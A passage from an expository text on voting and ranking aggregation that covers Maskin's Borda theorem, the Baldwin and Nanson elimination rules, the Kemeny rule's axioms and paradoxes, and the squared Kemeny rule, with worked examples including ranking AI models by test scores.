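The weaker condition still rules out the usual kind of vote splitting. Maskin's example is loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Donald Trump first, John Kasich second and Marco Rubio third. Another 25 percent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third, and the remaining 35 percent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third. Trump wins under plurality with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their lists, Kasich would win by 60 to 40. Rubio is not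 ranked between Kasich and Trump in either case, so the weaker condition requires Kasich and Trump to finish in the same order both times. Plurality violates the condition by reversing them. The Borda count puts Kasich first in both cases.

Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that accepts any lists, treats all voters alike and all options alike, responds to improvements, and satisfies both the modified condition and what he calls ranking consistency. Continuity means roughly that the order of two options can't flip without passing through a tie. Ranking consistency means that if separate groups of voters each produce the same order without ties, the first option in that order must also come first when the groups are combined. This is much weaker than Young's consistency axiom. Maskin finds that instant runoff voting satisfies ranking consistency, and so does the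 Kemeny rule. The modified condition therefore separates the Borda count from the standard alternatives.

A special case shows why the theorem leads to Borda points. Suppose every list is ABC, BCA or CAB. Equal numbers of each must give a tie, by the symmetry argument also used in Young's proof. A is directly above B in ABC and CAB, while in BCA B is above A with C in between. By the modified condition, the order of A and B can then depend only on the share of BCA lists. They tie when that share is one third, so A must be ahead when it is smaller and B when it is larger. The Borda count gives the same result, since each BCA list puts B two points ahead of A and each of the other lists puts A one point ahead of B. Borda had to assume that a gap of two places counts twice as much as a gap of one, but here it is derived.

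The proof treats the voters as a continuum, which guarantees that exact ties occur. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the theorem to a finite number of voters. Instead of continuity, they require that a small change in the voters' preferences not change the result too much.

Gendler (2024) proves in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that, with four or more options, the Borda count is the only rule that accepts any lists, treats all voters alike and all options alike, respects unanimity and satisfies Maskin's condition. The theorem holds for finite electorates and does not assume continuity or ranking consistency.

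The exception is the case of three options, for which Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs a rule that satisfies the same conditions and sometimes reverses the Borda order. The rule sorts the lists into two families, one with ABC, BCA and CAB and the other with the remaining three rankings. It computes Borda points within each family, multiplies them by 2 plus that family's share of all the lists, and adds the results. With 31 voters, suppose 19 place A directly above B, 8 place B above A with C between them, and 4 place B directly above A. B leads by one Borda point. But the 19 and the 8 belong to the same family, which favours A by 3 points and has a multiplier of 2 + 27/31. The other family favours B by 4 points, with a multiplier of only 2 + 4/31. A therefore wins by 267/31 to 264/31. Nobody would propose this rule for real use, but it shows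 that for three options Maskin needs something like ranking consistency to reach his conclusion.

Maskin's condition doesn't solve the problem of added entrants, though. He works with a fixed set of options, so he treats an option that stays out as one that every voter ranks last. A spoiler is then an option that changes the winner when some voters move it from last place to first. The modified condition prevents this, because an option ranked first or last is never between two others.

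Z's position also affects the result. If Z were last in all five lists, three would be XYZ and two YXZ, and X would win by 8 points to 7. Moving Z up one place in the two YXZ lists makes them YZX, so X loses two points and Y wins. No list puts Z first in either case, so Z isn't a spoiler in Maskin's sense, and his condition permits the reversal.

Maskin could reply that Y ought to win, since Z's position suggests a stronger preference in the two lists that rank Y above X. But this assumes that X, Y and Z are interchangeable beforehand, and a copy of Y is not interchangeable with X. If Z always lands directly below Y, it falls between Y and X in every list that ranks Y higher and in no list that ranks X higher, however strong the preferences are. The Borda count then treats every preference for Y as strong and every preference for X as weak. Maskin defends the assumption by arguing that a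 society may choose its rule long before it knows which options will come up. This defence is fair for options that arise by chance, but weak for options that somebody enters after learning the rule.

There is also less reason to infer the size of the gap between two AI models from how many models rank between them, since tests usually report scores. Maskin has good reasons for not asking voters how strongly they feel, because nobody can check the answers and voters have an incentive to exaggerate. Those reasons don't apply to test scores, although scores from different tests are hard to compare.

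### Dropping low scorers and counting again

Two old repairs to the Borda count eliminate options in rounds and recount the points after each round. The Baldwin rule (1926) eliminates the lowest scorer, while the Nanson rule (1882) eliminates every option with an average or lower score. Under both, options that last longer rank higher. Goto and Nakada mention elections at the University of Melbourne and in the city of Marquette, Michigan, as practical uses. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 after the counting proved too complicated.

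Both rules drop Z from the five lists, and X then beats Y by 3 to 2. In the running example, the average score is 19, so both rules drop C, and the final order is ABC instead of BAC.

The Nanson and Baldwin rules can also disagree with each other. For example, six ACB lists, five BAC and two CBA give A 17 points, B 12 and C 10. The Nanson rule drops both B and C because they score below the average of 13, so A wins. The Baldwin rule drops only C, which has the lowest score, and B then beats A by 7 to 6.

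A Condorcet winner always wins under the Baldwin and Nanson rules, because it remains the Condorcet winner among whichever options are left and so scores above the average in every round. Goto and Nakada prove that a rule that eliminates options by Borda score always elects the Condorcet winner if and only if it never drops an option with an above-average score. For example, with ten ABC lists, three BCA and six CBA, A has 20 points, just above the average of 19, and a rule that dropped A would eliminate the option that a majority ranks first. Among the rules that meet this condition, the Baldwin rule drops as few options as possible in each round and the Nanson rule as many. John H. Smith showed in 1973 that, when a rule eliminates options by points, only Borda points make it possible to guarantee that the Condorcet winner wins.

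Goto and Nakada also derive the two rules from axioms close to Young's. They keep neutrality and cancellation. They weaken faithfulness, so that when there is a single list, its first option only has to survive the first round. They restrict consistency to the options that drop out in the current round. For example, if two groups of lists would both drop an option, the merged group must drop it too. The one new axiom is that, once some options have dropped out, the rule must order the rest as if they had been the only options.

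These five axioms imply that the decision in each round depends only on Borda scores, with a cut-off no higher than the average. The Condorcet winner therefore always wins, even though none of the axioms refers to majorities. Freeman and colleagues had assumed this in their 2014 axiomatisation of the Baldwin rule. Each rule is then singled out by one further requirement. For the Baldwin rule, if two groups of lists would both drop some of the same options, the merged group must drop exactly those. For the Nanson rule, an option that ties with every other option must drop out at once. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a second proof of the Baldwin result, which avoids linear algebra by using copies of a profile in which some options have exchanged names.

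The new axiom prevents some of the reversals that entry causes. If the option that finishes last withdraws, the order of the others stays the same, so an option like Z that finishes last can't change the winner. But if B withdraws from the running example, C still beats A.

The repairs don't make the count immune to clones either. Suppose two clones of C join the running example, with the three adjacent in every list and each order of the three equally common. B then has 50 points, A has 38 and each of the three clones has 34. The average is 38, so the Nanson rule drops A along with the clones, and B wins instead of A. The Baldwin rule still elects A in this example, but two such clones of C change its winner in the profile of six ACB lists, five BAC and two CBA. A then has 39 points, each clone has 23 and B has 22, so the rule drops B, the previous winner, first.

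## How the Kemeny rule works and which axioms single it out

The Kemeny rule compares whole rankings instead of giving points for positions. It measures how far apart two rankings are by the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, gives the example of CAB and ABC, which disagree about A and C and about B and C, so their distance is 2. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. CAB becomes ABC in two swaps, with ACB in between. With three options the distance ranges from 0 to 3, and with ten it can reach 45.

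A Kemeny ranking is a ranking with the smallest total distance to the lists. In the running example, ABC is at distance 0 from the six ABC lists, 1 from each of the three BAC lists, and 2 from each of the five BCA and five CAB lists. Its total distance is 3 + 10 + 10 = 23.

The tallies give the same total faster, because each list adds 1 for every pair on which it disagrees with the ranking. Eight lists place B above A, five place C above B and ten place C above A, which again makes 23. The 19 lists contain 57 pairwise comparisons, so the other 34 agree with ABC. Young calls the number of agreeing comparisons the support for a ranking. The ranking with the smallest total distance always has the largest support.

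| Ranking | Total distance | Support | Majorities it contradicts | Their total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 23 | 34 | C over A | 1 |
| BCA | 25 | 32 | A over B | 3 |
| BAC | 26 | 31 | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| CAB | 31 | 26 | B over C | 9 |
| ACB | 32 | 25 | B over C, C over A | 10 |
| CBA | 34 | 23 | A over B, B over C | 12 |

The Kemeny ranking is therefore ABC, and the Borda order BAC comes third of the six.

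### Reversing the cheapest majorities

The last two columns lead to a second form of the rule. A ranking that agreed with the majority on every pair would still disagree with minorities of 8, 5 and 9 lists, for a total distance of 22. Each time a ranking contradicts a majority, it disagrees with the larger group instead of the smaller one, which adds the margin between them to its total. Each total distance in the table is therefore 22 plus the margin in the last column.

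Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, states that in general a ranking's total distance equals the sum of the smaller tallies, which is the same for every ranking, plus the margins of the majorities that the ranking contradicts. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means removing every cycle by reversing majority results with the smallest possible total margin. In the running example, the only result to reverse is C over A, which has a margin of 1. If the majorities form no cycle, the majority order is the Kemeny ranking.

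With three options, the Kemeny rule resolves a cycle by reversing its smallest majority. In Condorcet's example with 60 voters, that is A's majority over B, 33 to 27. Reversing it gives the ranking BCA, which has a support of 104. The next best ranking, ABC, has 100. Under Condorcet's assumptions about how voters err, BCA is also the ranking most likely to be correct.

With four options, cycles can share a majority, and breaking each cycle at its weakest majority may reverse a larger total margin than necessary. Suppose B beats both C and D by 9, A beats B by 5, C and D each beat A by 3, and C beats D by 1. As Truchon describes it, Condorcet's method was to delete the weakest majorities one after another until no cycle remained. Here this deletes C over D, C over A and D over A, leaving A over B and B over both C and D. A therefore comes first, and C and D have no order between them. The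 Kemeny rule reverses only A over B, a margin of 5, because keeping that majority would mean reversing both C over A and D over A, whose margins total 6. Its ranking is BCDA.

### A median of rankings

The median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The Kemeny ranking is a median in the same sense, because it is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the lists. If more than half of the numbers are equal, the median is that number, however far away the others lie. Likewise, if more than half of the lists are identical, they form the majority on every pair, so their ranking is the Kemeny ranking.

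The mean lacks this property. For example, given three XYZ lists and two YZX lists, the Borda count puts Y first.

| Ranking | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ | 4 | 8 |
| YXZ | 5 | 5 |
| YZX | 6 | 12 |

The median is XYZ and the mean is YXZ, which is also the Borda order. Kemeny had left open the choice between median and mean. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, argue for the median using an example with the same two results. The mean does not always match the Borda order. In the running example, the squared distances total 43 for ABC, 47 for BCA and 56 for BAC, so the mean is ABC, the same as the median.

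The rule also resembles a median in giving little weight to extremes. A list of ten options with A first and B last gives A nine more Borda points than B. Under the Kemeny rule, the same list counts once for A over B, as it would if they were next to each other. With only two lists, the median may not be unique, because both lists are Kemeny rankings, and so is any ranking that keeps every order on which the two agree.

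Kemeny justified his distance with axioms, including the triangle inequality, a condition on when one ranking lies between two others, and a kind of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Young and Levenglick object that people who combine rankings care about the properties of the resulting decisions, and that a natural distance doesn't guarantee good decisions.

### Young and Levenglick's three axioms

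Young and Levenglick consider rules that return a ranking, or several rankings if they tie. They prove that the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies three conditions.

- Neutrality: as in Young's theorem about the Borda count, the options' names make no difference.
- Consistency: if two separate groups of lists have any resulting rankings in common, those common rankings are exactly the results for the two groups together.
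- The Condorcet property: if a majority places A over B, no resulting ranking has B directly above A. If A and B tie and are neighbours in a resulting ranking, the same ranking with A and B swapped is also a result.

The Kemeny rule is neutral because it never uses the options' names. It is consistent because a ranking's total distance from two groups of voters combined is the sum of its total distances from each group. If ABC has the smallest total for each group, no other ranking can have a smaller sum, and a ranking can equal that sum only if it ties with ABC in both groups.

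The split of the running example used earlier for the Borda count shows this. The first group has three ABC, one BAC, three BCA and three CAB lists, and ABC and BCA tie for best with a total distance of 13 each. In the other nine lists, ABC is best with 10, and BCA has 12. ABC is the only ranking that is best in both groups, and it is also best overall, with a total distance of 23 against 25 for BCA.

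The Condorcet property holds because swapping two neighbours in a ranking does not change the order of any other pair. In the running example, BAC cannot be the Kemeny ranking because swapping B and A lowers the total number of disagreements by 3, which is A's margin over B. If A and B were tied, the swap would leave the total unchanged.

Under this condition on neighbours, a Condorcet winner must come first, because otherwise some option that it beats would stand directly above it. For the same reason, an option that loses to every other must come last. In the profile of XYZ and YZX lists, X beats each copy of Y by 3 to 2, so X stays first however many copies enter.

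None of the three axioms is redundant. The Borda count violates only the Condorcet property. A version of the Kemeny rule that counts one particular pair twice violates only neutrality. Slater's rule, which picks the rankings that contradict the fewest majorities whatever their margins, violates only consistency. In the running example it returns ABC, BCA and CAB, since each contradicts one majority. If one more CAB list is added, consistency requires CAB alone, because that list by itself gives CAB. But the cycle remains, so Slater's rule still returns all three.

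### Consistent rankings and inconsistent winners

Young's theorem about the Borda count uses a consistency axiom about winners, which only positional rules and their refinements satisfy. The Kemeny rule is not positional, so it violates this version of consistency. Combining two copies of the running profile with a third group of 19 lists, ten ACB and nine CAB, produces a violation.

| Group | A against B | B against C | C against A | Kemeny ranking |
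|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running profile | 11–8 | 14–5 | 10–9 | ABC |
| Running profile again | 11–8 | 14–5 | 10–9 | ABC |
| Ten ACB, nine CAB | 19–0 | 0–19 | 9–10 | ACB |
| All 57 lists | 41–16 | 28–29 | 29–28 | CAB |

A comes first in each group, but C beats both A and B when all the lists are counted together. This doesn't violate consistency for rankings, which doesn't apply here because the third group's ranking differs from the others.

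Every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this problem. Whichever option such a rule elects in the running profile, a majority ranks some rival above it. Suppose we add a group in which the elected option narrowly beats that rival and both easily beat the third option. The elected option wins in the new group, but with enough copies of the running profile, the rival wins overall. Young and Levenglick use a similar argument to prove that no rule can both always elect the Condorcet winner and choose winners consistently.

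An AI model could top the Kemeny rankings for both the coding tests and the reasoning tests, and still lose first place when the two sets are combined. That is a good reason for someone who only needs a winner to dislike the rule. Consistency for rankings rarely helps in practice, because it applies only when both sets of tests produce the same complete order. Ten models have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so two different sets will seldom agree on one. Consistency is still a reasonable requirement for a rule that outputs a ranking, and Young and Levenglick doubt that people would accept a rule that violated it.

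### Why no other rule satisfies them

As with the Borda count, the first step is to show that the result depends only on the margins. If every pair ties, then by the Condorcet property, swapping any two neighbours in a winning ranking gives another winning ranking. Such swaps lead from any ranking to any other, so every ranking wins. By consistency, adding a group in which all pairs tie therefore doesn't change another group's result. The argument with reversed lists from Young's proof then works as before.

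By consistency, two copies of the running profile have the same results as one. The doubled profile has margins of 6 for A over B, 18 for B over C and 2 for C over A. Three groups of lists together produce these margins.

| Lists | Margins | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Two each of ABC, BCA, CAB | 2 on each majority of the cycle | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| Two each of ABC, CAB | 4 for A over B, others tied | ABC, ACB, CAB |
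| Eight each of ABC, BCA | 16 for B over C, others tied | ABC, BAC, BCA |

In the first group, the Condorcet property excludes BAC, ACB and CBA, because each places some option directly above one that beats it. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the group unchanged, so by neutrality the other three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, must all be results. In the second group, C ties with both other options and can therefore move anywhere, but B can never be directly above A. In the third group, A ties with both other options and can move anywhere, but C can never be directly above B. Only ABC appears in all three rows, so by consistency it is the only result for the whole profile.

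The first row shows why the two theorems lead to different rules. In Young's proof, a cycle ties all three options, so adding or removing cycles doesn't change the result, and removing them puts B ahead. Under the Kemeny rule, each option also comes first in one of the tied rankings. But the other three rankings, including BAC, are not in the tie, so removing the cycle can change the result.

For more than three options, Young and Levenglick use induction and the geometry of the set of possible margins. They also prove a stronger result by replacing the Condorcet property with a much weaker condition, that an option tied with every other may stand anywhere in the ranking. Only three neutral and consistent rules satisfy this condition: the Kemeny rule, the Kemeny rule with its rankings reversed, and the rule that always returns every ranking. Requiring a rule to return a single list unchanged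 leaves only the Kemeny rule. The majority principle therefore follows from the axioms, even though none of them involves majorities that aren't ties.

The Borda count satisfies the other requirements for rankings, so its disagreement with the Kemeny rule is over whether to accept the weaker condition. With the two lists ABC and BCA, A ties with both B and C, while B beats C by 2 to 0. The Kemeny rule returns ABC, BAC and BCA, but the Borda count returns only BAC. Young and Levenglick regard A as no better and no worse than any other option. A football league would also put A in the middle, since A drew twice, while B had a win and a draw and C a draw and a loss. This uses B's win over C to place A, which the weaker condition forbids.

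Lederer warns that authors often misstate the theorem's Condorcet property, requiring only that a Condorcet winner come first. This weaker requirement doesn't single out the Kemeny rule. For example, a modified rule could choose among tied Kemeny rankings by Borda distance, the sum of squared differences in position. It would still be neutral and consistent and would always put a Condorcet winner first, but from the same two lists, ABC and BCA, it would return only BAC.

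### Local independence

The Kemeny rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but it satisfies a weaker version called local IIA. If some options are consecutive in a Kemeny ranking, their order there is also a Kemeny ranking of those options alone. Suppose a Kemeny ranking of ten models has D, E and F in places four to six, in that order. Then DEF is a Kemeny ranking of those three. If another order of the three were closer to the input rankings, using it in places four to six would bring the full ranking closer too, because every pair that involves another model would stay in the same order. Removing the top or bottom option therefore leaves the rest in an order that is still a Kemeny ranking.

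In the running example, A still beats B after C is removed, and B still beats C after A is removed. If B is removed, C moves ahead of A by 10 to 9. Local independence permits this reversal because A and C were not adjacent in the ranking. Under the Borda count, removing C, the last option, and recounting the points reverses A and B.

In 1988 Young published a second characterisation of the Kemeny rule, which replaces the Condorcet property with local independence. Under this condition, two neighbours in a resulting ranking must stand in the order that the rule would give them if they were the only options. If the rule would tie them, the ranking with the two swapped must also be a result. The order of two options on their own may depend only on how each list orders those two. Young proved that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition, treats all voters alike and all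 options alike, reproduces a single list, and is consistent for rankings. The majority principle also follows from these axioms, because with two options, opposite lists cancel and the remaining lists all favour the same option.

Lederer proves a variant that requires continuity instead of the condition about swapping ties, and places both methods in one family. Under these rules, a ranking gains points for each pair it orders the same way as a list and loses points for each pair it orders the opposite way. The number of points may depend on the positions of the two options in the list. One point for every pair gives the Kemeny rule, and points equal to the difference between the two positions give the Borda count. With the Borda points, the three BAC lists in the running example give B over A one point each and the five BCA lists give it two each, for a total of 13. The 11 lists with A above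 B give A over B one point each, so B leads by 2, the same as its lead in Borda scores.

If C withdraws but its places on the lists still count towards the gaps, the Borda count keeps B ahead of A. The order reverses only if C is deleted from the lists before counting. Under the Kemeny rule, it makes no difference whether C stays on the lists, and Lederer proves that this is true of no other rule in this family.

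### The extended Condorcet criterion

Local independence concerns adjacent options in a finished ranking, while the extended Condorcet criterion can settle much of the order before anyone has found a Kemeny ranking. If the options fall into two groups, and every member of the first beats every member of the second, then the whole first group must rank above the whole second group. Otherwise, some member of the second group would stand directly above a member of the first, and swapping them would lower the total distance.

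Together, the two groups must contain all the options. In the running example, C beats A, but the criterion does not require C to rank above A, because B belongs to neither group. A can rank above C because A beats B and B beats C. When the first group has a single member, the criterion requires a Condorcet winner to come first. The Borda count therefore violates the criterion in the profile of XYZ and YZX lists.

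The same reasoning applies to any number of groups, each beating all those below it. Truchon proves that Kemeny rankings found separately for each group can be joined into a Kemeny ranking of the whole, which also reduces the computing. In the women's short programme at the 2002 Olympics, this fixes the places of 18 of the 27 skaters, including the top five. The other nine belong to two groups with majority cycles, six skaters in places 6 to 11 and three in places 20 to 22. Of the 720 possible orders of the six, only 31 never place a skater directly above one who beats her. Four of those 31 tie for the most support, each agreeing with 80 of the judges' 135 pairwise comparisons.

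## Where the Kemeny rule fails

One weakness of the Kemeny rule is that several rankings can tie for the smallest total distance, as four did for the Olympic skaters. The tied rankings need not be similar. *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule* (Saari and Merlin, 2000) gives an example with ten lists: four ABC, four CAB and two BCA.

| Ranking | Total distance |
|---|---|
| ABC | 12 |
| CAB | 12 |
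| ACB | 14 |
| BCA | 16 |
| BAC | 18 |
| CBA | 18 |

A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The last two majorities share the smallest margin, and reversing either one breaks the cycle. Reversing C over A gives ABC, and reversing B over C gives CAB. Both are Kemeny rankings, but C is last in one and first in the other. ACB, which puts C in the middle, is worse than either because it contradicts both narrow majorities.

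### One list in a thousand

If each group of lists is a hundred times as large, one list out of a thousand can determine whether C finishes first or last. If one ABC list changes to CAB, the margin of C over A rises to 202 and that of B over C falls to 198, so CAB is the only Kemeny ranking. If one CAB list changes to ABC instead, the only Kemeny ranking is ABC. Saari and Merlin object that a small change in the lists should change the result only slightly.

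A single list can also change a Borda order, but only when scores are nearly tied. Here A has 1,200 points, C has 1,000 and B has 800, and neither change moves any score by more than two points.

A defender of the Kemeny rule can answer that the two rankings fit the votes almost equally well. After the first change, CAB agrees with 1,802 of the 3,000 pairwise comparisons and ABC with 1,798. This is a fair answer if the ranking as a whole matters, but not for a committee deciding whether to hire C, who is first in one ranking and last in the other.

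Ties also occur with real data. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) combines three rankings of 25 cities, weighting income per head at 40 percent and air quality and sunshine at 30 percent each. Four rankings tie. They differ in the positions of a few cities, by one to three places, and slightly increasing the weight on income leaves only one of them. Round weights make such ties likely. With these three, every margin is 20, 40 or 100 percentage points, so different sets of reversed majorities often have the same total margin.

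### Publishing all the rankings, or averaging them

One response to ties is to publish every Kemeny ranking, which fits Young and Levenglick's definition of the rule. In the ten-list example, readers would learn that A is above B in both rankings and that the two rankings disagree about C's place. But there can be too many to publish. Two opposite lists of ten options, for example, leave all 3,628,800 possible orders tied.

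Truchon instead proposes sorting the options by their average position over all the Kemeny rankings, with ties where the averages are equal. He calls the result the mean Kemeny ranking, provided that, for at least one of the Kemeny rankings, it does not reverse the order of any pair.

Averaging the tied Kemeny rankings works for the six Olympic skaters in places 6 to 11, whom Truchon labels F to K. Skater I is 7th, 9th, 10th or 11th in the four Kemeny rankings, and their average order is FGHIJK, which is one of the four. Averaging also works for the lists ABC, BCA and CAB, which are all Kemeny rankings and average to a three-way tie.

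Averaging the Kemeny rankings fails for the three skaters in places 20 to 22. Their two Kemeny rankings are UTV and TVU, and the average is TUV, which reverses one pair from each. The same happens in the ten-list example, where ABC and CAB average to ACB. Truchon rejects the average in such cases because it is less probable than either Kemeny ranking under Condorcet's assumptions.

He suggests choosing a Kemeny ranking at random, or taking the one closest to the Borda order or to the order by number of majorities won. For the three skaters, neither Kemeny ranking was closer to either order, so he simply picked TVU. A published table that omits such a choice makes the result look more precise than it is.

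### When an option withdraws

In the running example, B's withdrawal moves C from last place to first. Larger profiles allow bigger changes. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by 8, while D beats A by 4, and A beats C and B beats D by 2 each. The Kemeny ranking is ABCD, which contradicts only the majority for D over A. If the runner-up, B, withdraws, the rule reverses the smallest remaining majority, A over C, and the ranking becomes CDA, so A falls from first place to last.

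Removing a candidate can also move another from last place to first. *Review of paradoxes afflicting various voting procedures* (Felsenthal 2010) gives an example in which the Kemeny rule ranks the candidates D, C, B, A. If B drops out, A becomes the Condorcet winner and finishes first. A beats both D and C, but its loss to B is at least as large as those two wins combined, which keeps it last while B is running.

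Under the Borda count, adding one option that finished last reversed the order of three others. The Kemeny rule does not allow this. By local independence, removing the option in first or last place doesn't change the order of the rest. Removing an option from the middle can't completely reverse the order either, if at least three others remain and no pair is tied. At least two of those remaining were neighbours in the old ranking, so the upper one beats the lower one. A complete reversal would place the lower one directly above the upper one, which the Condorcet property forbids.

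Saari and Merlin also show that if the options are split into groups as finely as the extended Condorcet criterion allows, an option's withdrawal can change only the order within its own group. In the women's short programme of 2002, 18 skaters were alone in their groups, so any of them could have withdrawn without changing the order of the others. If there is no majority cycle, every option is alone in its group and no withdrawal changes the order of the others. The Borda count lacks this guarantee, since Z's withdrawal from the XYZ and YZX lists changes the winner even though there is no cycle.

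### Copies that count several times

A cycle also makes the Kemeny rule vulnerable to clones. Suppose four copies replace C in the running example, and every list puts the copies in the same order. Each copy beats A by 10 to 9 and loses to B by 14 to 5. Placing A above all the copies now contradicts four majorities, each with a margin of 1, instead of one. Placing B first and A last contradicts only A's majority over B, which has a margin of 3. Because 3 is less than the total of 4, B now wins and A comes last.

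The table gives the total margin that each order contradicts. Copies stay together in all of these orders.

| Options | A, then B, then C | B, then C, then A | C, then A, then B | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 | 3 | 9 | ABC |
| Two copies of C | 2 | 3 | 18 | ABCC |
| Three copies of C | 3 | 3 | 27 | ABCCC and BCCCA |
| Four copies of C | 4 | 3 | 36 | BCCCCA |
| Ten copies of A | 10 | 30 | 9 | C first, B last |

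The copies of C decide whether A or B wins without helping C, although no evaluation has changed its order of A and B. Copies can also hurt the option they resemble, since ten copies of A put C first. But under the Borda count, adding weaker copies of an option helps that option.

This happens because the Kemeny rule adds margins. A's one-vote defeat by C counts once for every copy, even though the 19 evaluations contain no new information about A. Some rules that always elect the Condorcet winner avoid this problem. *Split Cycle* (2020) proposes a rule that compares margins without adding them. The rule discards the weakest majority in each cycle and elects every option that no remaining majority beats. In the running example, the weakest majority is always a copy's win over A, so A wins however many copies of C there are. But the rule does not produce a full ranking, and it can leave several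 options tied for first.

### When extra lists hurt the option they favour

Adding evaluations can also cause a problem known in elections as the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a worse winner by voting than by staying home. According to *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021), Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams introduced the term for a narrower failure, in which voters cause an option to win by ranking it last, and Hervé Moulin later used it for any case in which a voter would have done better to abstain.

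In 1988 Moulin proved that, with four or more options and 25 or more voters, the no-show paradox can occur under every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced the number of voters to 12 by translating the problem into logical formulas for a computer to check. The computer also constructed such a rule that avoids the paradox for four options and up to 11 voters.

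The Kemeny rule does much worse than this limit. Brandt and colleagues prove that with only four voters, one of them can get a better winner by abstaining. Suppose the voters' lists are ADCB, DCBA, CBAD and BADC. A beats D, D beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by 3 to 1, and the other two pairs tie. All four lists are Kemeny rankings, so a tie-break has to choose the winner. Suppose it chooses D, whom the CBAD voter ranks last. If that voter had abstained, ADCB would have been the only Kemeny ranking, and A, whom the voter prefers to D, would have won. The four lists are symmetric, so under any tie-breaking rule, some voter ranks the winner last and would have got a better one by abstaining.

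With three options, the paradox does not occur if ties are settled alphabetically. The Kemeny winner is then the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and Moulin showed that electing this option does not cause the paradox.

In a stronger form of the paradox, adding lists that rank an option first makes that option lose. Felsenthal gives an example with nine options: X, Y and seven others. In the first seven lists, X beats each of the seven others by 4 to 3, each of them beats Y by 4 to 3, and Y beats X by 6 to 1. The Kemeny rule puts X first and Y last, which contradicts only Y's majority over X, with a margin of 5. Putting Y first and X second would contradict the seven others' majorities over Y, each with a margin of 1, for a total of 7.

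Then two more lists arrive, both with X first and Y second. Y still beats X, by 6 to 3, and now also beats each of the seven others by 5 to 4. Y is therefore the Condorcet winner and takes first place from X. The example depends on the seven others being clones, meaning that they are ranked consecutively in every list. If they were a single option, X would not have come first even before the two lists arrived.

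According to Brandt and colleagues, Pérez found that all but two of the common rules that elect the Condorcet winner have this stronger defect. One exception is the maximin rule, which elects the option whose worst defeat is smallest, but it can elect an option that loses to every other. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) shows that no rule can always elect a Condorcet winner, never elect an option that loses to every other, let a few extra lists resolve any tie, and also guarantee that new lists with the winner first don't make it lose. The Kemeny rule meets the third condition because adding a copy of one of the tied rankings makes that ranking the only Kemeny ranking. It also meets the first two, so it must fail the fourth.

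All these examples concern only the winner. Lederer and colleagues measure how far the whole ranking is from a voter's list, and by this measure extra lists can't backfire under the Kemeny rule. If the new lists are closer to the old result than to some other ranking, they add less to the old result's total distance, so the other ranking can't overtake it. In Felsenthal's example, the two new lists disagree with the new result on one pair and with the old result on at least seven. The paradox is therefore a serious objection when people use the rule to choose a single winner, but much less so when they use the full order.

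### Overruled minorities

Lederer and colleagues object that the Kemeny rule always adopts a ranking held by more than half of the lists. In their example, the user of a hotel website wants to sort by price, reviews and location, with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The Kemeny ranking is the order by price, so reviews have no effect even though the user asked for them to count.

Minority lists can lose their influence even when no single ranking has a majority. Suppose 30 percent of the weight is on ABCDE, 30 percent on BCADE, 10 percent on BCDEA and 30 percent on EDCBA. The Kemeny ranking is BCADE, and it would stay the same if the EDCBA lists changed to BCDAE, although BCDAE is much closer to the other rankings. The four rankings lie on a path that leads from ABCDE to EDCBA in ten swaps, and the Kemeny rule picks the median position on this path, however far away the lists on either side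 are.

In the comparison of cities, income had only 40 percent of the weight, but the top five cities in the Kemeny ranking were the five richest. Two of them, Zurich and Dublin, were among the five least sunny. The lists for air quality and sunshine often disagreed about which of two cities was better, and income then decided which ranked higher.

A smaller group can also outweigh a larger one if its members' rankings agree more closely. Lederer and colleagues generated rankings that scattered around two opposite orders, with 55 percent around one and 45 percent around the other. The Kemeny ranking was the centre of the larger group when both groups scattered equally, but the centre of the smaller group when that group was much more tightly clustered.

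Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the lists are noisy estimates of one correct order, a majority that agrees on a complete ranking is strong evidence for that ranking, and a tight cluster may contain the more accurate judges. Lederer and colleagues accept the majority principle for such cases and for elections, but they object to it when the lists measure different things that are all supposed to count.

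### Squaring the distances

One proposed fix is the squared Kemeny rule, which replaces the median with Kemeny's mean, the ranking with the smallest total squared distance to the input rankings.

Suppose two lists disagree on d pairs and the first has a share w of the weight. A ranking on a shortest path between them is k swaps from the first list and d − k from the second. The Kemeny rule minimizes the weighted distance, wk + (1 − w)(d − k). This changes at a constant rate as k grows, so the minimum is at one end, and the Kemeny rule picks the heavier list. If the distances are squared, the total is wk² + (1 − w)(d − k)², which is smallest when k = (1 − w)d. The resulting ranking agrees with each list on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that list's weight, up to rounding.

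Lederer and colleagues tried this on six hotels in New Haven, where the price and guest-score rankings disagreed on ten pairs. With 70 percent of the weight on price, the squared rule followed the price order on seven of the ten. Each further ten percentage points of weight on price moved the result one swap closer to the price order, while the Kemeny ranking would switch straight from the guest-score order to the price order at 50 percent. For the cities, the squared rule's top five were San Francisco, New York, Sydney, Toronto and Dubai, which was first for sunshine but 11th for income.

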